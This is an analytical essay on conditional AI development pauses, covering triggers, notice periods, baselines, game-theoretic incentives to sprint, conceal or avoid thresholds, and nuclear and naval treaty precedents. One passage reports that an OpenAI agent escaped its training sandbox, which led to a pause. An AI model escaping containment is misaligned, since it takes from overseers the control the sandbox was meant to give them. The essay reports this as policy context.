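# Rushing, concealment and threshold avoidance under conditional AI pauses

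## What is a conditional AI pause, and what can set one off?

A conditional AI pause is a commitment to stop or slow AI development once a stated condition is met. The condition might be that a model can do something dangerous, that a rival has nearly caught up, or that enough other developers have promised to stop as well. The parties would mainly be frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), though governments could agree on a pause by treaty or impose one by law.

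An unconditional pause, by contrast, starts at once or on a fixed date, whatever the models can do. The best-known call for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on technological threats to human survival, published an open letter asking all laboratories to halt training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that tens of thousands of people signed but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

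The case for a conditional pause emerged in the same year. Its defenders argued that a later pause would come when stronger models exist, so safety researchers could spend it studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones. They also expected a conditional pause to win wider support, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and to be easier to start, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since made a blunter argument about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study such risks made little sense then.

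The defenders of conditions also conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain, less likely to start too late, and harder to game because it has fewer components. They set aside the worry about gaming in the short term because they thought the leading companies cared at least a bit about safety. They may have been right, but that was a judgement about a few firms in 2023, and it offers little guidance about a pause that would make a company lose its lead.

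### The parts of a pause

Suppose five companies sign an agreement. If an outside laboratory finds that any signatory's model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, all five must stop training more capable models sixty days after the finding. Each may keep selling and using the models it has finished by then. Training can resume once the laboratory judges that the safeguards against such attacks work.

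The laboratory's finding is the trigger, the event that starts the obligation. The obligation is the ban on training more capable models. A milder one might cap the rate of progress or how much computing power (compute) a company may use in a training run. The sixty days are the notice period. The laboratory judges both whether the trigger has occurred and whether the condition for restarting holds, though an agreement could give those jobs to different bodies.

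The baseline is the date or level from which the agreement measures each party's permitted position. In the example, it is the day the stop becomes binding. If the companies could instead keep only what they had finished by January, they could not use a model completed during the sixty days.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark named some of these parts in *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 Anthropic essay on the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. They wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Felstead, who reports the remark, calls these sensible design choices. The notice period and the baseline also matter, though they can seem minor by comparison, because they determine what a developer stands to gain from the last weeks before a pause. That potential gain causes some of the difficulty with conditional pauses.

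### What can start one

Triggers differ in what the parties have to watch: a model, a competitor, or the list of those who have joined.

- Danger: a company stops training when its newest model fails a test for the ability to help develop a biological weapon.
- Rivalry: two leading companies slow down once a third comes within six months of them.
- Participation: a company stops once every other frontier developer has verifiably done the same.

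The word "fails" can mislead here. A model fails a test of dangerous capabilities by succeeding at the dangerous task.

A danger trigger has to be based on something measurable. Test scores are the obvious choice, but drafters could also use a proxy such as training compute or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. Each proxy measures danger only indirectly.

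A rivalry trigger starts a pause when a competitor gets close, on the theory that a close race tempts everyone in it to skimp on safety. Many developers would instead pause only while they have a comfortable lead, and resume when a rival approaches. Anthropic has voiced the fear behind that position, which is that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Both versions depend on how close the rival is, which the rival knows best and may not want to share.

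Participation conditions are common in treaties, many of which enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, and if systems existed for verifying that developers elsewhere had really stopped. This is an expectation, not a promise, and those systems do not yet exist. A developer might want such a condition because, according to the essay, a company that stops alone changes who the front-runner is and accomplishes little else.

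An agreement can also combine triggers. The five imaginary companies might agree that their pact takes effect only when all five have signed (a participation condition) and that training stops only after a failed test.

### Who has to stop

Agreements with the same trigger can differ in who has to stop. Under an individual obligation, only the developer that crosses the threshold has to stop, while a joint obligation requires every developer in the agreement to stop as soon as any one of them crosses it.

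In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of its AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This was an individual pause, so OpenAI's competitors were free to continue. If the January agreement had been in force and the escape had counted as a trigger, they would have had to stop as well.

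If only the developer that crosses the line must pause, it loses time to its rivals. A joint obligation stops the rivals too, and a developer that has fallen behind may be glad of the interruption. The same company might therefore want to hide a result under one agreement and publicise it under another, so a claim about the incentives a pause creates means little unless it specifies whom the pause binds.

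### Coordinated Pausing, the standard example

Most later discussion of conditional pauses starts from *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It sets out a plan for frontier developers to stop work together when tests reveal a dangerous model. Such testing was new at the time, and outside testers had recently examined models including GPT-4. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

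The plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people or finding weaknesses in software.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already on the market, and withholds related research from publication.
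3. The other developers learn of the failure, from the developer itself, from a public announcement or through a third party. They too stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and puts controls in place. Other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which might sensibly be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

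The second step obliges an individual developer, and the third makes the obligation joint. The trigger throughout is danger. There is effectively no notice period, since the failed test starts the pause, and there is no common baseline. What a developer may keep doing depends on whether its models are "similar" to the one that failed in architecture, size, training data or compute. Alaga and Schuett left the measure of similarity for future research to settle.

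Alaga and Schuett also leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause. They explain that pauses are so intrusive that they should be rare, which favors a high threshold, but a threshold set too high would fail to stop the dangerous models the scheme is meant to catch. The same problem arises at the end of the pause, when someone has to decide what counts as safe enough. If nothing binds the other developers, Alaga and Schuett expect them to want to resume before the one whose model failed.

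Who makes these decisions depends on which of four versions of the scheme the parties adopt.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everybody's models | The auditor |
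| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett preferred any of the other schemes to voluntary pausing, because a developer that tests its own models can design the tests, deliberately or not, so that the results stay below the danger threshold. They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best mix of desirability and feasibility. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer and could see at least part of what each was doing. They doubted that developers would sign a binding contract with one another, and even if they did, a company could decide to pay the penalty and carry on. Developers might also hire different auditors, but then it would be hard to agree on one danger threshold across different tests, and developers who lag behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

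Felstead still describes this as the most developed pause proposal, and explains why American companies would hesitate to sign it. Under US antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to limit output is illegal whatever the reasons for it, and a joint pause looks very much like one. The features that would make a pause work (commitments, duties to notify, verification, penalties) would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. The voluntary version carries little legal risk because it contains no agreement. The mutual auditor is easier to defend than a direct contract, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement among themselves.

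### Where matters stand in December 2026

Nothing of that kind binds the frontier developers today, but since 2023 their leaders have begun to ask for a coordinated slowdown themselves. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less concerned about the law than Felstead is. He said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

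Six AI companies then signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, still found no new laws and no real enforcement.

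Supporters of a slowdown have not agreed on what should trigger it. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

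In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from the same day, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want legislation to slow it. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, this would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. The trigger here is different because the wait starts whenever a model is completed, whether or not it has failed any test. Although Amodei avoids the word "pause", such a rule is a commitment to slow down when a particular event occurs, so it raises the same questions as the others.

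Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, but that principle doesn't specify what would trigger a pause. Some people in government dislike the whole approach. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, wrote that Amodei's plan amounted to "regulatory capture" because only large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs.

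In the meantime, companies have acted alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With leads that small, the exact terms of a joint pause would matter a great deal to the companies under it, and they would have reasons to respond in ways its drafters did not intend. A developer that expects a pause may sprint, working faster to be further ahead when the pause takes effect. It may conceal its progress from rivals, evaluators or governments so that an obligation does not start or a breach goes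 unseen. Or it may practise threshold avoidance, keeping the measured quantity just below the trigger so that the obligation never applies.

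## Why would a coming pause make developers speed up?

In ordinary competition, a company that releases a better model leads for only a few months, because its rivals study the model and spend more on their own research until they have something similar. But if a joint pause requires every developer to stop on the same date, whoever is ahead on that date stays ahead until the pause ends. This makes progress just before the pause worth more than progress at other times.

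A pause freezes the ranking only among the developers who stop, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader halts alone, the follower takes about twelve months to catch up, because most of its early progress (81 percent in Gan's calibration) comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. The six- and twelve-month figures are judgements that Gan takes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even if those figures are wrong, a paused developer's lead over a rival outside the agreement shrinks, so sprinting before a pause is most tempting when the pause binds every serious rival.

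### Two developers and six months' notice

Suppose two developers, A and B, have the same score on a capability scale. All the numbers here are hypothetical. Each developer normally gains 10 points a month. It can gain 12.5 by sprinting, which costs an extra $300 million a month. A pause on both developers will start in six months and last 24 months. During the pause, each point of lead earns the leader $10 million a month and costs the other developer the same amount.

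If A sprints and B does not, A gains 15 extra points (2.5 a month for six months). The sprint costs A $1.8 billion, and the lead brings in $150 million a month, or $3.6 billion over the whole pause. B ends up $3.6 billion worse off. If both sprint, they finish level, and each has spent $1.8 billion without gaining a lead.

The table shows the results in billions of dollars, compared with what happens if neither sprints.

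| | B keeps its normal pace | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its normal pace** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3.6, B: +1.8 |
| **A sprints** | A: +1.8, B: −3.6 | A: −1.8, B: −1.8 |

Sprinting leaves A $1.8 billion better off whatever B does. If B keeps its normal pace, A earns $1.8 billion by sprinting. If B sprints, A loses $1.8 billion by sprinting too, but would lose $3.6 billion by holding back. The same is true of B, so sprinting is what game theorists call a dominant choice for both companies. Both would do better in the top left corner of the table, where they both keep their normal pace, than if they both sprint, but neither can bring that about alone.

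Sprinting also affects the rest of the world, because the pause then holds a more capable model in place for two years. When both developers sprint, the frontier freezes 75 points above where it started instead of 60. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason for concern, using a scenario in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming every human expert. A twelve-month pause at the beginning adds only 0.028 to the accumulated danger while developers wait, because the early model is fairly harmless, and it saves 0.201 later. Pausing becomes less beneficial the later it starts, and from month 12.8 onwards it adds more danger than it removes. If developers sprint before a fixed date, AI is further along in this progression when the pause starts.

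Whether sprinting pays depends on how long the pause lasts. Each month of sprinting costs $300 million and adds 2.5 points to the lead, which earn $25 million a month. The sprint therefore breaks even after twelve months of pause. The length of the notice period doesn't change this result, because a longer one raises the cost and the gain in the same proportion. Including what the lead earns while it builds up, about $450 million over six months, would lower the threshold to nine months. Without any pause, the sprint would lose money. If B also sprinted and closed the gap over the following six months, A's lead would average 7.5 points during that time and earn only $450 million.

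A conditional pause may also never happen. A developer that sees a 50 percent chance of a pause expects twelve months of pause on average, which is only just enough for the sprint to break even. Doubt about whether the condition will ever be met therefore weakens the incentive to sprint, which is a point in favour of a vague agreement.

The example uses a calendar date, but a capability trigger produces much the same race. Suppose the pause binds both companies as soon as either has gained 60 points. If A alone sprints, it reaches 60 after 4.8 months, when B has gained 48. A's 12-point lead is then worth $2.88 billion over the pause and has cost $1.44 billion. Sprinting is still the dominant strategy if the pause lasts more than twelve months. The public harm is different, because the frontier stops at 60 points whether or not the companies sprint, but sprinting gets it there sooner and leaves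 everyone else less time to prepare.

The 15 points matter only because the agreement lets a developer keep what it has on the binding date, which a backdated baseline would not allow. Arithmetic can't show how strongly real companies respond, so the evidence for that has to come from earlier limits in other industries.

### Can a company that is already racing go any faster?

One objection is that AI companies already work as fast as they can. If a developer could go 25 percent faster for $300 million a month, it would presumably have done so by now, and notice of a pause would not make it speed up.

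Anthropic, at least, is unlikely to have left easy ways to speed up unused, because its filing for a stock market listing shows that it is already in a hurry. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the company's success depends on access to computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as having AI improve AI, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

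But a developer can race hard without putting every chip into research. It divides its compute between research and customers, and it can change the split. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three racing developers each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. In this model, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. To go 25 percent faster, a developer needs about 1.56 times as much research compute (1.25 squared), which means raising its research share from 50 to 78 percent.

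Gan also asks what happens when being early matters more. In the baseline, a developer one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the commercial prize. When Gan makes the contest twice as decisive, that figure rises to about 6, the developers raise their research share to the 95 percent limit, and a period of rapid progress that would have taken 18 months takes 14.6. A pause that locks in the ranking plausibly raises the stakes in a similar way. The model is weak evidence for the size of the effect because the 50 percent is an assumption, each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout, and the payoff excludes customer revenue. Gan's developers are restrained by their share of the risk of catastrophe, but real developers also have to cover their expenses.

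Those bills make some ways of sprinting look much worse than others. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion, or about $1.5 billion and $2.7 billion a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Suppose a company of this size follows Gan's split and sprints by cutting customers' share of compute from 45 to 17 percent. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue a month, and in the two-developer example the sprint would break even only if the pause lasted more than five years. The company could reduce the loss by cutting off free users first, but this still seems an expensive way to gain 15 points.

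Renting extra compute would be cheaper. If half of the $1.5 billion goes to research, 56 percent more research compute costs roughly $420 million a month, and the sprint pays for itself once the pause lasts longer than 17 months. Six months at this rate would cost about $2.5 billion, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, so money would hardly be an obstacle. There are also chips that the leading developers do not use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Other firms hold the rest and may not be willing to rent it out at six months' notice.

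How much a developer can speed up also depends on how much of its compute it already uses for research. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and its figures imply another $2.7 billion for serving customers. On those numbers, research already took about 60 percent of the total. To go 25 percent faster with the compute it has, a company in that position would have to raise that share to 94 percent, which would mean giving up nearly all of its customers.

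Hiring more people or working them harder would probably not speed a developer up much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running models as the things that could limit a speed-up. Whether a shortage of one limits progress depends on how well the others can substitute for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In one of its two models, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, researchers and compute can barely substitute for one another, so extra researchers without extra chips would add little. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats algorithmic progress as driven by experimental compute alone, though partly to keep the model simple.

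The objection is partly right. A 25 percent sprint is near the upper end of what a leading developer could manage and would depend on finding chips to rent, but a smaller sprint looks quite feasible.

### Stockpiling for the restart

A developer can also prepare for the end of the pause. This work might not improve its best model by the binding date, so measuring capability on that date could miss it entirely.

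Training data is the clearest example of something developers could stockpile before a pause. They increasingly train new models on material that existing models produce, such as worked solutions and graded attempts at difficult tasks. With six months' notice, a company could run its best model around the clock to generate such material, store it, and start training on it as soon as the pause ended. AI Futures Project discusses this problem for the simplest pause it can think of, a rule that companies must spend all of their compute on serving outside customers. It warns that companies "might frontload data generation for later usage" and that their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run their models. It suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders and not to train on their customers' data. Those promises would not cover data that a company had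 stored before the pause.

It is harder to tell whether an expected pause leads developers to stockpile chips. A company that buys chips early can use them to speed up its work before the pause, and if the agreement allows it to keep serving customers, it can earn money from the same chips during the pause. Stockpiling would then cost very little. But developers want more chips anyway, and there is little public evidence on whether the prospect of a pause has changed anyone's orders.

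The amount of compute developers have at the end of a pause could matter more than their lead at the start. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do with it. After a 24-month pause they would have sixteen times as much, and with square-root returns their research would go four times as fast. A 15-point lead that took a month and a half of normal work before the pause would then take about eleven days. Most of the benefit of sprinting therefore has to come during the pause, while stockpiled compute helps afterwards. A company that expects a short pause may do better to stockpile compute than to sprint.

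This is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. AI Futures Project describes unused compute under an international agreement as "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast burst of progress once the agreement dissolves. The favourable result for early pauses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rose faster than that, the rush to catch up after a pause could add risk.

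### Why firms that want to stop may stop too late

The two-developer example takes the stopping date as given, whereas *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing firms would choose to stop. Each firm's technology advances at the same fixed speed until the firm stops, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any moment. The chance of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

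Developing a little longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but also creates some percentage chance that they disappear. The firm keeps developing as long as the first percentage is larger than the second.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop. A firm with an active competitor has at least as much to gain from continuing, so the last firm to stop never stops earlier than that. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. That belief makes the firm as optimistic as possible about getting ahead. Since even a firm that optimistic would stop there, a firm that stops at this point can count on its rival to see it and stop too.

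In one of their examples, the firms' shares of the market depend on how far apart their technologies are, and the upper limit is

(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀]

where β is the rate at which a firm's own technology makes its market more valuable, γ is how strongly customers favour the better product, λ₀ is the danger at the start and κ is how fast the danger grows. Take β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, which are among the values they plot. If customers don't care who is ahead (γ = 0), both limits are about 1.0. With γ = 1 the lower limit rises to about 1.9 and the upper one to about 3.5. Competition for customers can carry a dangerous technology more than three times as far, even though both firms see everything and neither makes a mistake.

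A firm may also learn of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In that case, whoever stops first falls behind for a while and still faces the danger, so each firm would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, it is rational for both to race until disaster comes. If it is short, both always stop eventually, but they may overshoot the upper limit by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

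Finally, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other:

- When trust is low, every equilibrium (every outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing its own plan) is a race that ends in disaster.
- When trust is moderate, stopping together at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever.
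- When trust is high, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and there is a ceiling on the chance that two rational firms race forever. The ceiling falls with the square of the odds that each gives the other of being rational.

Trust doesn't have to be very strong to count as high. With the paper's illustrative values and an average delay of two units of time, trust is low when each firm gives its rival less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, and high from about 17 percent. If each firm puts that chance at 50 percent, two rational firms race forever at most 4 or 5 percent of the time. These percentages would change with other values, so we can infer little from them about OpenAI and Anthropic. Faster news can also backfire, because a firm then loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

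This explains why firms that would like to stop might stop late, but not why a developer would speed up, since both firms move at a fixed speed. Late stopping may be the more serious difficulty for a pause that depends on participation, because each developer can wait to sign until it has seen the others sign.

Fudenberg and Koh's follow-up paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), comes a little closer to modelling a sprint. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and restart whenever it likes, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. Mutual restraint cannot last if the danger is slight, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium once the danger is severe. In between, the firms could settle into either. A leader that plans to pause sometimes races a bit further first, then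 waits for its rival and for safety knowledge to catch up. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. However, the model still has no announced date and assumes development costs nothing, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a company would pay to be further ahead on a particular day.

### When a developer has no chance, or only one

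In the two-developer example, a point is worth as much to the company behind as to the company in front. Suppose instead that only first place is rewarded, and that B is 40 points behind. A 15-point sprint would no longer help B. B loses either way, but it still has a stake in avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone, and it can reduce that risk by stopping first. If A can see that B has really stopped, A can slow down, take more care and still win.

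This argument for pausing from behind works only if B has no realistic chance of winning, would gain nothing worthwhile from coming second, and finds A's victory tolerable. A must also be able to check that B has stopped, and must value the lower risk more than the time it gives up. These conditions could hold late in a race between unequal rivals, but they seem unlikely while the leading American companies are so close together.

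Formal models give the idea mixed support. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. If both regard losing control of AI as bad enough, compared with the benefits of winning, each does best to pause, including the one behind. Both race if they are nearly level, the winner would gain a large advantage, and they fear catastrophe less. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A state that is behind will therefore pause only if it also fears losing control of AI enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that is behind also has reason to keep racing because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait for it.

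The other special case is a prize so large that no agreement to pause can hold. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, starts from a standard result about repeated games. Rivals can keep an agreement when continued cooperation is worth more to them than cheating once, but only if the game continues. If some level of capability lets its owner outpace everyone else for good, the game ends when somebody reaches it, and the threat of later punishment does not deter the winner. In the two-developer example, suppose that level is 70 points above the start. At normal speed, both companies are at 60 when the pause binds. A company that sprints reaches the level after 5.6 months and wins before the pause begins, so the twelve-month threshold no longer matters.

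The temptation could also grow with time. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that as models become more valuable, there is more money in carrying on, which makes a later pause harder. He concedes that people who lose their jobs to AI might create enough political pressure to outweigh this.

A commenter on the essay argues that if a company rushes to build a system it can't control, the AI may win and the company lose along with everybody else. A pause that improves the odds of keeping control would then be worth something even to a company that could cheat successfully. The essayist replies that the prize then becomes a lottery, and that those who still choose to cheat will be the most reckless. That seems right, but it is a narrower claim than the essay's title. When the prize is decisive, a promise to pause fails if at least one capable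 developer believes it could reach the winning level in time and control what it had built.

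## Did earlier limits set off a rush before they took effect?

Several past limits gave the people they covered enough warning to rush before they took effect, though in some cases those people did nothing unusual. The evidence of what they did ranges from official lists of explosions to newspaper reports.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The halt would start ten weeks later, on 31 October, when the three countries would open talks on a permanent ban. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that all three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October.

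The yearly counts below show the jump. The American figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), and exclude tests run jointly with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapons history, and include explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
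| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

Both countries more than doubled their testing in 1958. Some of the American increase came before the announcement, including 22 tests at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific between May and July. But the United States then carried out about 39 tests in the ten weeks of notice, more than in all of 1957. Three took place over the South Atlantic and 36 in Nevada, according to an official chronology that the human rights group ICAAD hosts in its collection of government papers on nuclear testing. *Operation HARDTACK II Nuclear Events, 1958*, in the same collection, lists 13 Nevada explosions between 16 and 30 October. Seven released less than a kiloton, and one had no measurable yield.

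The count for the whole of 1958 probably mixes a response to the moratorium with growth that would have happened without it, and nobody can separate the two using annual totals. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) gives two reasons for the burst. Weapons laboratories expected a moratorium and rushed as many types of device to the test range as they could, and the arms race was speeding up anyway. The laboratories also had more than ten weeks' warning, because the Soviet Union had called for a joint moratorium early in 1958 and had announced a halt of its own at the end of March.

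The laboratories were storing up knowledge, since measurements stay useful and a design that has worked in a test can still be built during a moratorium. The advantage from one extra autumn of testing probably didn't last, though. The moratorium held for nearly three years, but in 1961 and 1962 the two countries carried out 244 more tests, more than twice as many as in 1958.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 58 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet restart but managed only ten that year, and President Kennedy put off atmospheric tests until the following spring. Burr and Montford say that the Soviet military had pressed Khrushchev to break the moratorium, just as the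 Pentagon was pressing Kennedy.

Judging by the pace of the tests, the Soviet Union had very likely been preparing while the moratorium was still in force, since a series of that size would have been hard to improvise. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005) explain in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* that almost all technical information about the Soviet programme was secret until 1987, and that much of what researchers now know comes from books and memoirs published after that. If the Soviet Union did prepare during the moratorium, it gained more from being ready for the restart than from its extra tests in 1958.

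### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a narrower limit, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months later. At least one side had asked for the delay in order to rush. General Ernest Graves, who was closely involved on the American side, recalled in an oral history that his colleagues insisted on 18 months before the treaty took effect so that they could complete programmes that needed high-yield tests. They also won extra money for this work.

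The rush did not show up in the annual number of US tests, which was 24 in 1973, 22 in both 1974 and 1975, and 20 in 1976. The kind of test changed instead. The Department of Energy's list records a series of high-yield tests in March 1976, the last month in which they were allowed, and its compilers added two new size categories for that month, 200 to 500 and 500 to 1,000 kilotons. Graves remembered that the laboratories had difficulty completing the programme, but he judged it a success overall.

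The Soviet side had less reason to hurry. Khalturin and colleagues report that Soviet underground tests were largest in the early 1970s, and that the biggest, at about 4.2 megatons, took place in September 1973, before the two countries signed the treaty. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that by then both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. He cites 18 Soviet tests and seven American tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973. The treaty may have been easy to agree on partly because both militaries had already done most of the testing it would forbid.

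Officials could also protect their programmes by arguing for a looser limit instead of testing faster. Graves recalled that the first American proposal was 50 kilotons and that his side got it tripled. By contrast, a former American official told Timerbaev that the US military wanted 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, brought the figure down. Both accounts are recollections, and Timerbaev's is second-hand, so the exact sequence is uncertain. Soviet agencies wanted room for one or two tests of more than a megaton, but Timerbaev and his fellow delegates decided to leave the number to the two leaders.

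Here the gain from testing early outlasted the notice period because the limit had no end date. A warhead design that had passed a high-yield test by March 1976 kept its value for as long as the country wanted to build it. The two governments observed the limit from the planned date, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. The White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) explains that the president would not ask the Senate to ratify the treaty until a separate agreement covered peaceful nuclear explosions, because a country could disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion.

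### The dispute over the battleship Mutsu

The naval powers that met in Washington in November 1921 wanted to stop building battleships and fix the size of their fleets. The United States proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 for itself, Britain and Japan. Countries would have to scrap unfinished ships, so whether they could keep a ship depended on whether it was finished when the conference met. Japan wanted to keep its newest battleship, the Mutsu, which was nearly finished.

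The value of a nearly finished project depends on how the rules treat unfinished work. A press report from that November, preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, describes a method of comparing fleets in which a ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship. This rule rewards every extra week of shipyard work before the count, while an all-or-nothing rule concentrates the reward in the last few weeks before completion.

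On 13 December the chief American, British and Japanese delegates discussed what the others could build if Japan kept the Mutsu. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, first proposed that the United States finish two of its own battleships, the Colorado and the Washington. Arthur Balfour of Britain objected that his country had no comparable ships, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. The next day a correspondent reported, in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, that the United States had agreed to let Japan keep the Mutsu and that Britain would get new ships, so a limit meant to stop construction led to more of it.

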